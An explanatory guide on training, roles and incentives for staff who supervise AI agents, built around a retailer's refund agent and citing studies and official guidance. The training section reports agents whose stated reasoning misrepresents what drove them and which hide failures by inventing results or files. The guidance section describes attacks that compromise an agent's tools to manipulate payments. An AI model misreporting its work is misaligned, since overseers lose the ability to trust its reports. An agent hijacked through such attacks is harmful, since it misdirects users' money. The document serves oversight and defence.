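# Training, Playbooks and Incentives for Staff Who Supervise AI Agents

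## What supervising an AI agent involves and why it is hard

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, update databases and make payments, and they usually leave an employee in charge of what the agent does. That employee is a supervisor, meaning anyone whose job includes approving, monitoring, interrupting or correcting an agent's actions. Few supervisors have the word in their job title; a customer-service clerk, for example, becomes one when an agent takes over refunds. There should also be an agent owner above the supervisor, a named person accountable for what the agent may do and for its results.

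### From answering to acting

When a customer emails a retailer to say that a coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank, a chatbot can explain the returns policy or draft a reply, and a clerk does the rest. An agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the policy, decides how much to refund, sends the payment, closes the case and writes to the customer. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a simple language-model application has a model, instructions and sometimes a memory. An agent also has planning, which lets the model lay out a series of steps, and tools, which let it change things in other systems.

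The clerk can throw away a chatbot's bad sentence, but the agent's mistake may put money in the wrong account. The agent's steps also build on one another. If it matches the email to the wrong order at the start, the date check, the amount and the closing note will all agree with each other, so the file will look correct to the supervisor.

Supervisors also have much more to review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Supervisors are therefore responsible mostly for decisions they did not make.

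### Four levels of human involvement

A person sees more of that work beforehand when there are more checkpoints, where an agent must wait for human approval. IMDA distinguished four levels in the January version of its framework, which it revised in May.

| Level | What the human does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | The clerk approves the order lookup, the amount, the payment and the email |
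| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | The clerk approves each payment and may rework a case midway |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | Refunds up to $200 go out at once; larger ones wait for the clerk |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | All refunds go out; the clerk reads a sample of closed cases the next morning |

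The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long history of such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Singapore's version draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper leaves open the design question of how to prevent "meaningless approvals" when the user is an approver.

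The question is serious because the levels describe how supervision is arranged, not how much attention the supervisor pays. A clerk who clicks through four hundred approvals a day without reading them is in the top row of the table on paper, but in practice is in the bottom row without the audit that row includes.

### What a supervisor does

Supervising an AI agent involves six tasks. Before the agent starts, the supervisor instructs it on which policy applies, which sums need approval and which accounts to leave alone. The supervisor then approves or refuses its actions at checkpoints, monitors it while it runs, interrupts it when it goes wrong, corrects what it has produced, and reports the problem to someone who can prevent it from happening again.

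*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as observing a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds or legal standards. Its definition of intervention ranges from correcting one output or halting a process to redesigning the system. The paper adds a condition that companies easily overlook, which is that the overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to act on it. A clerk who notices duplicate payments but has to find a manager before pausing the queue is responsible for oversight but lacks that control. Stop authority would provide it by giving the clerk the right to halt an agent at once, without asking permission and without penalty if the stop proves unnecessary.

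People spread their effort over these acts very unevenly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into instructions, planning with the agent and, above all, reviewing finished work, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. This was partly sensible, because they had cut their tasks into small pieces that finished quickly. Interrupting the agent also did not always help. One developer found that an agent that had strayed would not return to the task after a correction, so the developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and began again.

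### How supervision decays

A new supervisor may well start out careful. That care then declines in stages, each of which makes the next more likely. The evidence for this comes from separate studies, none of which followed one group of supervisors through all the stages.

Supervising an AI agent is hard first because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. Suppose the refund agent proposes $140 and gives a three-line reason, but the payment history, one click away, shows that the customer has already been refunded $140. A clerk who starts from the agent's figure tends to check only whether it looks reasonable, without opening the history they would have consulted if they had to work out the amount alone.

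In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the six, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks, which the researchers had warned everyone covered only the basics. Participants fixed these defects in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking supervisors whether they feel sure would have revealed very little. The overall rate is a weak guide to other tasks, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

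Supervision also becomes harder with repetition, because people pay less attention after many approval requests, most of them harmless. This decline is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, though nearly all of those requests may have deserved approval. An experiment that the company commissioned with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was announcing a product that replaces manual approval. Neither fact easily explains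 why the refusal rate fell by two-thirds over a session. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits to them, which suggests that people do object when a request gives them something to judge.

A supervisor who approves without reading also loses situation awareness, the technical term for perceiving what is happening and understanding what it means. When a $900 refund reaches the checkpoint, for example, a clerk who has read the day's cases knows that two similar claims came from the same address that morning, while one who has only clicked through them sees a single plausible claim. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who described the same distance from an agent's work. One spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how to change a font size in code that an agent had written.

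A visible failure makes supervisors more attentive again, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose checks had openly failed. They caught 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight.

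The underlying skill is the slowest to fade, and losing it may do the most harm. In the same experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Anthropic's June data show a similar pattern. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those by novices in the subject still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of those by experts. So a clerk who supervises refunds most needs to be good at refunds, but the agent has taken over the daily work that built that skill.

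### Bainbridge's ironies, and the claim that oversight weakens the overseer

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something is already wrong with the process. But manual skill fades without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had built up as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

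Watching was no easier. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, no person can check in real time that each decision is right. The person monitoring it can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

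Not all of this applies to a refund desk. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a nearly empty display, whereas an approval queue is busy and the danger is that staff approve requests out of habit. Unlike an aircraft emergency, a disputed refund can wait an hour while somebody thinks. The point about skill applies almost unchanged, and it is the one that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on.

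Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get a job done and police the agent at the same time, while intermediate actions pile up faster than anyone can review them. People respond with shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well. Relying on the agent then gives them fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt a conclusion, the habits that oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they do not claim to have observed. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as success, later versions of the agent will produce more of that output, and users will approve it even more readily.

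One of the three objections the paper considers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. This objection is the strongest of the three. Much of the evidence for lasting decline comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, rather than from measurements of agent supervisors over months. In the programming experiment, participants also fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. Practice may explain part of that gain, but the result suggests that people can improve when somebody tells them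 what they missed, and they often don't get that feedback in ordinary work.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but answer that tired readers will skim explanations, that explanations may be wrong, and that no interface can shorten a shift or ensure that the supervisor is competent. The last objection is that well-aligned systems, meaning systems that reliably do what people intend, will make oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences cannot produce that reliability while users prefer agreeable output to output that makes them think. Confidence in the resulting proposals should depend on how well they have been tested. These proposals range from enforced breaks to planted errors,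 which are known mistakes inserted into an agent's output to test the supervisor.

### Skilled monitoring or growing trust

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on records of real-world use to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

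Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. In its view, beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting, perhaps with better instincts for when to do so. The technology news site The Decoder instead stressed that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the figures. Approving every action provides frequent checks, though often perfunctory ones, and a user who turns approval off can only step in by interrupting until the work is done. Even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in eleven. But the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and many turns probably contain nothing worth stopping.

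The data do not include the number of errors that users missed, which would settle the matter. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught an error. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had enough help to go on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which call for more interruptions however vigilant the user is. People who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent worked well, so the curve may compare different people rather than the same people at different stages. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect users changing a setting they disliked. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans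 began with an automated check instead.

Software is also a favourable case for supervision, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The refund clerk has no such test, and a customer who is happy with a wrong payment may never complain.

### Why training, playbooks and incentives depend on each other

Suppose the clerk notices that the agent has issued four refunds in ten minutes, under four different names, to one bank account. Noticing this takes training, both in refunds and in how agents fail. The clerk then needs a playbook, a written procedure stating what triggers it, who may act, which steps to take and when to stop or escalate. Without one, the clerk may spend the next quarter of an hour asking who is allowed to pause the agent while it keeps paying refunds. The clerk must also be willing to use the playbook. If the retailer measures its staff by throughput,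 the amount of work agents complete in a given time, a pause counts against whoever ordered it, so the clerk has a reason to assume that the four customers are probably a family sharing an account and let the agent continue.

Improving only one of training, playbooks and incentives can therefore achieve very little. A bonus for careful review makes an untrained clerk slower without helping them see the errors, and the programming experiment showed that people can miss a fault while believing they have checked for it. A supervisor cannot follow a playbook that demands a full reading of every large refund if the agent sends sixty an hour and each takes five minutes to read. Mitchell and colleagues ask for overseers who are able to do the job well, want to do it well, and are rewarded for doing so. Overseers also need a pace they can keep up with. The safe operating speed is the highest rate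 of agent activity at which supervisors can still review what needs review and stop a failure before it exceeds a set limit of harm. This speed rises with the supervisors' skill and the clarity of their playbook, but a company that pays for output alone has a strong incentive to exceed it.

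## Assigning supervisory roles and meeting legal duties

Before a company trains anyone to supervise an AI agent, it has to decide who will do which part of the job. If a retailer puts "the customer-service team" in charge of its refund agent, each clerk may assume that somebody else is watching the totals. The division of work also determines what to teach, because a clerk who approves single refunds and an analyst who watches twenty agents need to know different things. European Union law governs some of these choices.

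### Six roles around one agent

The everyday user gives the agent work and uses the results. The approver decides at a checkpoint whether an action goes ahead. The monitor watches many agents at once, mostly through alerts and totals. The agent owner is accountable for the agent as a whole. The incident lead takes charge when something goes badly wrong, and the auditor checks afterwards whether the supervision worked.

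A mid-sized retailer might fill the roles as follows for an agent that pays refunds of up to $200 by itself and sends larger ones to a person.

| Role | Decides | Access | Stop authority | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday user (clerk) | Which cases the agent handles and what it should know about them | Own cases; no access to the agent's limits | The refund agent | Refund policy; what the agent can and cannot do |
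| Approver (a different clerk) | Whether each refund over $200 goes out, and for how much | Orders, payment history and the customer's earlier claims | The refund agent | Working out refunds by hand; signs of fraud |
| Monitor (operations analyst) | Whether a pattern across cases calls for a pause | Live totals, alerts and logs for all agents; no power to change a refund | Any agent | Normal volumes; how agents fail |
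| Agent owner (head of customer service) | The $200 limit, the agent's permissions, staffing, and when it restarts | All settings and reports | The refund agent, temporarily or for good | The refund business, its costs and the law |
| Incident lead (senior engineer) | What to shut down during an incident, whom to tell, and in what order | Logs, the agent's login credentials, emergency controls on payments | Any agent and the systems it uses | Payment systems; running an incident |
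| Auditor (from finance) | Whether approvals were sound, and what to report to the finance director | Read-only: closed cases, and who approved what and how quickly | The refund agent, on finding continuing harm | Sampling; refunds; no ties to customer service |

All six can stop the refund agent, but only the owner can restart it, because a mistaken restart can do much more harm than a mistaken pause. If a clerk pauses the agent for no good reason, some customers wait an hour for their money. If a clerk restarts it too soon, it may pay the same false claims again, and the retailer may never get that money back.

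The owner should be a person. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. That is enough to trace an action to its origin, but if the owner is a department, no one person has to explain why the limit was set at $200. IMDA offers a more useful rule of thumb on access, which is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may not issue a $900 refund should not be able to issue one through the agent.

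The monitor's job is probably the hardest to do well. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that an agent's logs are often so long and repetitive that it is hard to extract anything meaningful. Besides access to the logs, a retailer's monitor therefore needs a few alerts on important events, such as several refunds to one bank account.

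The auditor needs the full logs and assurance that nobody has altered them. The six agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. The same restrictions should apply to the agent owner, because the logs also record how well the owner's department performed.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A role can look complete in a table and still be impossible to carry out. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to check whether a role is workable. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

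The first condition is causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI tool's advice on university applicants may only need to be able to disregard it. The paper calls a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option". The second condition is epistemic access, meaning that the person has sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would happen next.

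The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. The paper's example is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which might be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

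Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together match a common definition of moral responsibility. On this account, if a company withholds the information or the working button that an overseer needs, the overseer is not morally responsible for the harm, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. A company that had the power, knowledge and control would be responsible. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating this as a legal definition.

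Suppose the retailer creates its approver role in a hurry. A senior clerk approves refunds over $200 between phone calls. The screen shows the order number, the amount and the agent's three-line reason. If nobody responds within ninety seconds, the payment goes out. The clerk's monthly bonus depends on how quickly the team closes cases.

This role fails all four conditions. The "refuse" button works, but most phone calls last longer than ninety seconds, so many payments go out before the clerk can press it. Without the payment history, the clerk cannot know that a customer has already received the money. The clerk cannot exercise self-control either, because nobody can concentrate on a refund while talking to another customer. The bonus also rewards the clerk for approving refunds.

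Sterz and colleagues think that training can in principle help with all four conditions, but it would do little for this clerk. A course could teach the clerk to look for duplicate payments, but the screen does not show the payment history needed to spot them. The retailer would first have to hold unanswered payments instead of releasing them, add the payment history to the screen, take the clerk off the phones during reviews and drop the bonus. IMDA also recommends the first change, advising companies to deny an action by default when supervisors can't be reached.

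The four conditions come from conceptual argument, not from an experiment that measured how well people oversee, though some experimental work is consistent with them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These results describe participants' perceptions rather than their performance, but a clerk who believes the refunds will go out anyway has little reason to open the payment history.

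The conditions are also more useful for identifying a bad role than for confirming a good one. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the definition suits different settings, and they do not try to specify how much effectiveness is enough. The retailer still has to decide whether five minutes with the payment history is sufficient for a $900 refund.

### Why the approver should not gain from approving

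*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, acknowledges that a system's designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. At most, they can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating. An employer can do more because it decides who gets the role and what it pays them for.

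Sterz and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a manager who uses an AI system for hiring. The manager must invite only the best candidates to interview, but must also oversee the system and correct unfairness in its ranking, and the only way to do that may be to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. The conflict can arise even when people act in good faith. A clerk who has spent a morning on a difficult refund case wants it closed, and will judge the agent's figure more leniently than a colleague would.

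For refunds over the limit, the user and the approver should therefore be different people. The agent owner also has a stake in the outcome, since they probably promised that the agent would save money, and a high rate of refusals makes that promise look bad. So the owner should not approve individual refunds, choose the auditor or set the auditor's pay.

Making approvers answer for their decisions helps only if approving and rejecting take similar effort. Sterz and colleagues expect people who have to explain their conduct to pay more attention, but warn that if overriding the system means filing a report, people may let a doubtful output through to avoid writing one. IMDA suggests that a company could require a written justification for either approving or rejecting a high-risk action. That removes the bias towards approval but makes every review slower.

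Separating the handling of cases from their approval is harder for a small team than a large one. Suppose three clerks handle a total of thirty refunds over $200 a day. A clerk who already knows the case needs five minutes to review it properly, and a colleague who has never seen it needs seven. Reviews then take two and a half hours a day without separation and three and a half with it. The extra hour is about 4% of the team's time if everyone works eight hours. Absences are a bigger problem. When one clerk is on holiday and another is ill, the third has nobody to approve their cases, and large refunds have to wait.

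The cheapest arrangement is for clerks to approve each other's cases, but a clerk may go easy on a colleague who will be reviewing the clerk's own work tomorrow. Someone outside the team should therefore read a sample of the approvals. If a business can afford only one kind of separation, I would keep the auditor separate, because nobody else checks the approver and an outside bookkeeper can check a sample in a few hours a month.

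A small team can use a second agent to lighten the approver's work, but not to replace the approver. The second agent may notice that an order number is wrong, but if it runs on the same model and reads the same records, it may also repeat the first agent's mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use "separation of duties" to mean separation between agents, for example one that reads data and another that acts on it. They accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want human approval as well when the stakes are high.

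### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of those stages and rewrote one of the three articles that matter most to supervisors. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which are either intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, or connected with products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

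| Provision | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | All providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to suitable people, monitor the system and act on risks | Same dates as Article 14 |

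Only Article 4 binds the retailer today, and it applies no matter how harmless the refund agent is. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", considering what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The article explicitly does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The European Union explains in the preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

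A retailer that runs a sensible training course does not breach Article 4 just because half its clerks fail the test, but it would still be unwise to let those clerks approve refunds. The minimum a company must do is less clear. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations.

The standard will be higher for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to build them so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

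According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article leaves companies free to organise their own staff, so it does not prescribe the six roles above, but a company will probably struggle to suspend a system without delay unless its staff know who is allowed to do it.

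This wording omits one of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the one concerning intentions. Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, and competence and training to epistemic access. Support could cover a manageable workload, and so self-control. But the wording alone would allow a company to appoint a competent, well-trained approver with full authority and pay that person a commission on every approval.

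An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not among the uses in Annex III. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an agent that sifts CVs or manages performance is high-risk, and a company that creates one takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, so adding a human approver does not change an agent's classification.

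IMDA suggests using data analytics to find supervisors whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If the retailer used an AI system for that and judged its clerks by the results, the system might well count as performance management. It would then, perhaps to the retailer's surprise, be subject to heavier legal duties than the agent the clerks supervise.

Systems already on the market or in use before the new dates will face the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies that run agents should not count on this exemption for long, because they often replace the underlying model and would have to judge each time whether the change is significant.

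### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's framework is voluntary. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than sixty companies. It covers four areas. The first is choosing suitable tasks for agents and limiting what the agents can reach. The second is making people meaningfully accountable, which includes allocating responsibilities, setting checkpoints and auditing whether human approvals still work. The third is technical controls, where IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions because blocking an agent's access to a tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it. The fourth is the responsibility of users, who need information, training and enough practice to do critical work by hand if the agents fail.

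In one of the framework's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency and varies its scrutiny by level. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects and, where appropriate, are tested. For the highest levels, MSD is building software that enforces its policies while the agent runs, because it does not consider monitoring sufficient.

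IMDA's example divides responsibilities among four groups. Leaders set goals, permitted uses and escalation processes. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set security rules, test defences and respond to incidents. Users must use agents responsibly, attend training and report problems. No group is explicitly responsible for auditing approvals, even though IMDA recommends such audits a few pages later. A company that copies the list should add an auditor from outside the product team, so that the team isn't checking its own work.

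PwC Singapore divides the work differently for a system of three agents that drafts research sections for internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the task is appropriate, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. The Technology Risk Management Team advises on risks and controls. The AI Factory unit designs and maintains the system and watches for changes in the underlying models. End users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

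The use case owner is similar to the agent owner in the table above, but PwC combines the everyday user with the approver. Combining these roles is easier to defend when the agent writes drafts than when it issues refunds. A specialist can rewrite a poor draft and probably has a professional reputation to protect, but once a clerk approves a wrong payment, the money has been sent. The case study also mentions no incident lead or auditor, though PwC may provide for them in its wider governance framework.

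The guidance from the six cybersecurity agencies is stricter. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the NSA in the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is needed at all before automating it. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary. The organisation's policies should also establish who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

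One of the agencies' scenarios shows why an agent still needs an owner after launch. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. In the retailer's case, the agent owner would have to review the permissions regularly, since neither the approver nor the monitor has a reason to check them.

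In another scenario, closer to the retailer's refund desk, an attacker enters through a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments. This makes it hard to regard a refund agent as low-risk by default. IMDA is more permissive and accepts that agents may make payments with human approval at significant points. The retailer can partly satisfy both the agencies and IMDA by capping what the agent can pay without human approval and cutting it off from other financial systems. The agencies give no figure for the cap, so the retailer has to judge whether $200 is low enough.

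### What AI companies disclose about their own agents

Companies that build agents also use them, so their own staffing could be a useful model. Tencent, which develops AI models and the messaging app WeChat, gives some detail in a case study for IMDA about CodeBuddy, a programming agent its engineers use. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands, and each user or organisation can adjust these defaults to the project's risk. The engineer who uses the agent therefore also appears to approve its actions. Tencent does not say who else watches the agents, how many agents one person supervises or who checks the approvals.

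Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, discussed earlier, also do not show how many employees watch the company's internal agents or which of those employees may stop an agent. A retailer therefore cannot take a staffing ratio from either company. It has to work one out from the number of requests its own agent sends and the time a proper review takes.

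## Training each role

Companies that divide up the supervision of an agent still tend to send everyone on the same course, usually one about getting good results from AI. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, write that most corporate training has covered basics such as prompting, and that few companies teach employees to direct and oversee agents. Both work for a consultancy and they give no count of companies, but their complaint is plausible, because a clerk can write excellent prompts without knowing which record would expose a duplicate refund.

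### From decisions to lessons

A useful curriculum starts from the decisions people in a role make. For each decision, the agent owner writes down what a good answer depends on, which wrong answer would do the most harm, and what the person would need to check to avoid it. Those notes become exercises and test questions.

The retailer's approver has to work out the right refund from the order, the returns policy and the payment history. The most expensive common mistake is paying a customer twice, so the approver has to practise opening the payment history and working out what the customer is owed, and the test has to include duplicate refunds. The retailer can leave out a lecture on how language models work, because none of the approver's decisions depends on it.

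People who don't know which decisions are theirs tend to redo the whole job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the system's weak spots or concentrated on borderline cases, and they asked for a clear account of their responsibilities. Monitors likewise need training in where to look. Approvers, however, must review every large refund, so they need enough time to do it.

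### The common core

Everyone who supervises the refund agent should know what it can access or change, how it typically fails, why its reports of its own actions may be wrong, and how to stop it.

The software company Workday gives its staff factsheets that list what each of its internal agents can and cannot do, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. For instance, a recruitment agent may compare candidates with the job requirements but may not change a worker's records. The retailer's factsheet would state that the refund agent can read orders, pay up to $200 and email customers, but cannot change anyone's bank details. Whoever writes it should copy the permissions from the live system, since the project plan may be out of date. Trainees can then try each forbidden action in a test copy and see whether the system blocks it.

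IMDA's list of typical failures includes hallucinations (invented information) and agents that get stuck in loops after an error. Mitchell and colleagues add mistakes with tools. An agent may invent a tool, use a real one with the wrong details, or misreport what the tool returned. At the refund desk, it might look up order 48172 instead of 48127.

Staff learn this better from cases in the company's logs than from a list of definitions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of five types of agent failure, asked participants who had experienced one what they had wanted, what the agent did, what went wrong, how they recovered and what they would change afterwards. A trainer could ask the same questions about each case.

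Trainees also need to learn that an agent's explanation is generated text and may be wrong, like the rest of its output. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions. In other work they cite, agents that ran into obstacles hid the failure by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources or making up files. If the refund agent writes that it checked the payment history and found no earlier refund, the approver should verify this. A good exercise is to show trainees several cases in which the agent's note and the system log disagree, and ask them which record to rely on.

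Finally, everyone should practice stopping the agent in a test copy, on the screen they use at work, until they can find the button without searching. They should also learn what stopping the agent cannot undo, such as a payment that has reached the customer's bank.

The words used in the course may matter too. Ferrazzi and Smith report research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when the work was attributed to an agentic "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith would still describe agents as teammates, but add clear standards and escalation rules. It would be simpler to write "the refund agent" throughout the training materials, without a first name or job title.

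### What each role adds

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes four levels of training for small and medium-sized companies. All employees learn the limits of AI and how to use it safely. The higher levels cover using AI in a particular job, supervising agents, and governance and operations, which includes permissions and incident response. Koch and Wellbrock say the framework still needs validation. It puts output review and monitoring on the same level, but approvers and monitors make different decisions, so the table below lists the two roles separately.

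| Role | Decision to practise | What it adds to the common core | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Pay, change or refuse a large refund | Working out refunds unaided; signs of fraud | Mixed cases, some with a wrong proposal |
| Monitor | Pause an agent or let it run | Normal volumes; what alerts miss; sampling | A recorded day with a failure that sets off no alert |
| Agent owner | Set limits, accept changes, restart the agent | Writing permissions; the cost of errors; legal duties | Judging a request to raise the limit from $200 to $400 |
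| Incident lead | What to shut down, and in what order | Login credentials; payment controls; preserving logs | Cutting off a test agent's access without losing its logs |

The monitor's course has to cover problems that trigger no alert. An analyst who has only practised responding to alerts will probably assume that nothing is wrong when none appear. The recorded day might contain forty small refunds to one postcode, each below every alert threshold, and the analyst would have to find them by looking at the totals.

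Agent owners mostly need practice in writing and reading instructions precisely. Koch and Wellbrock recommend a one-page charter for each agent, covering its purpose, users, data, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. In its case study for IMDA, the payments company Ant International says it is trialling a tool that sets out an agent's steps and constraints in plain text, then turns them into code once staff confirm them. A trainer could remove one constraint from a specification like this, such as the rule against refunding an order twice, and see whether the owner notices.

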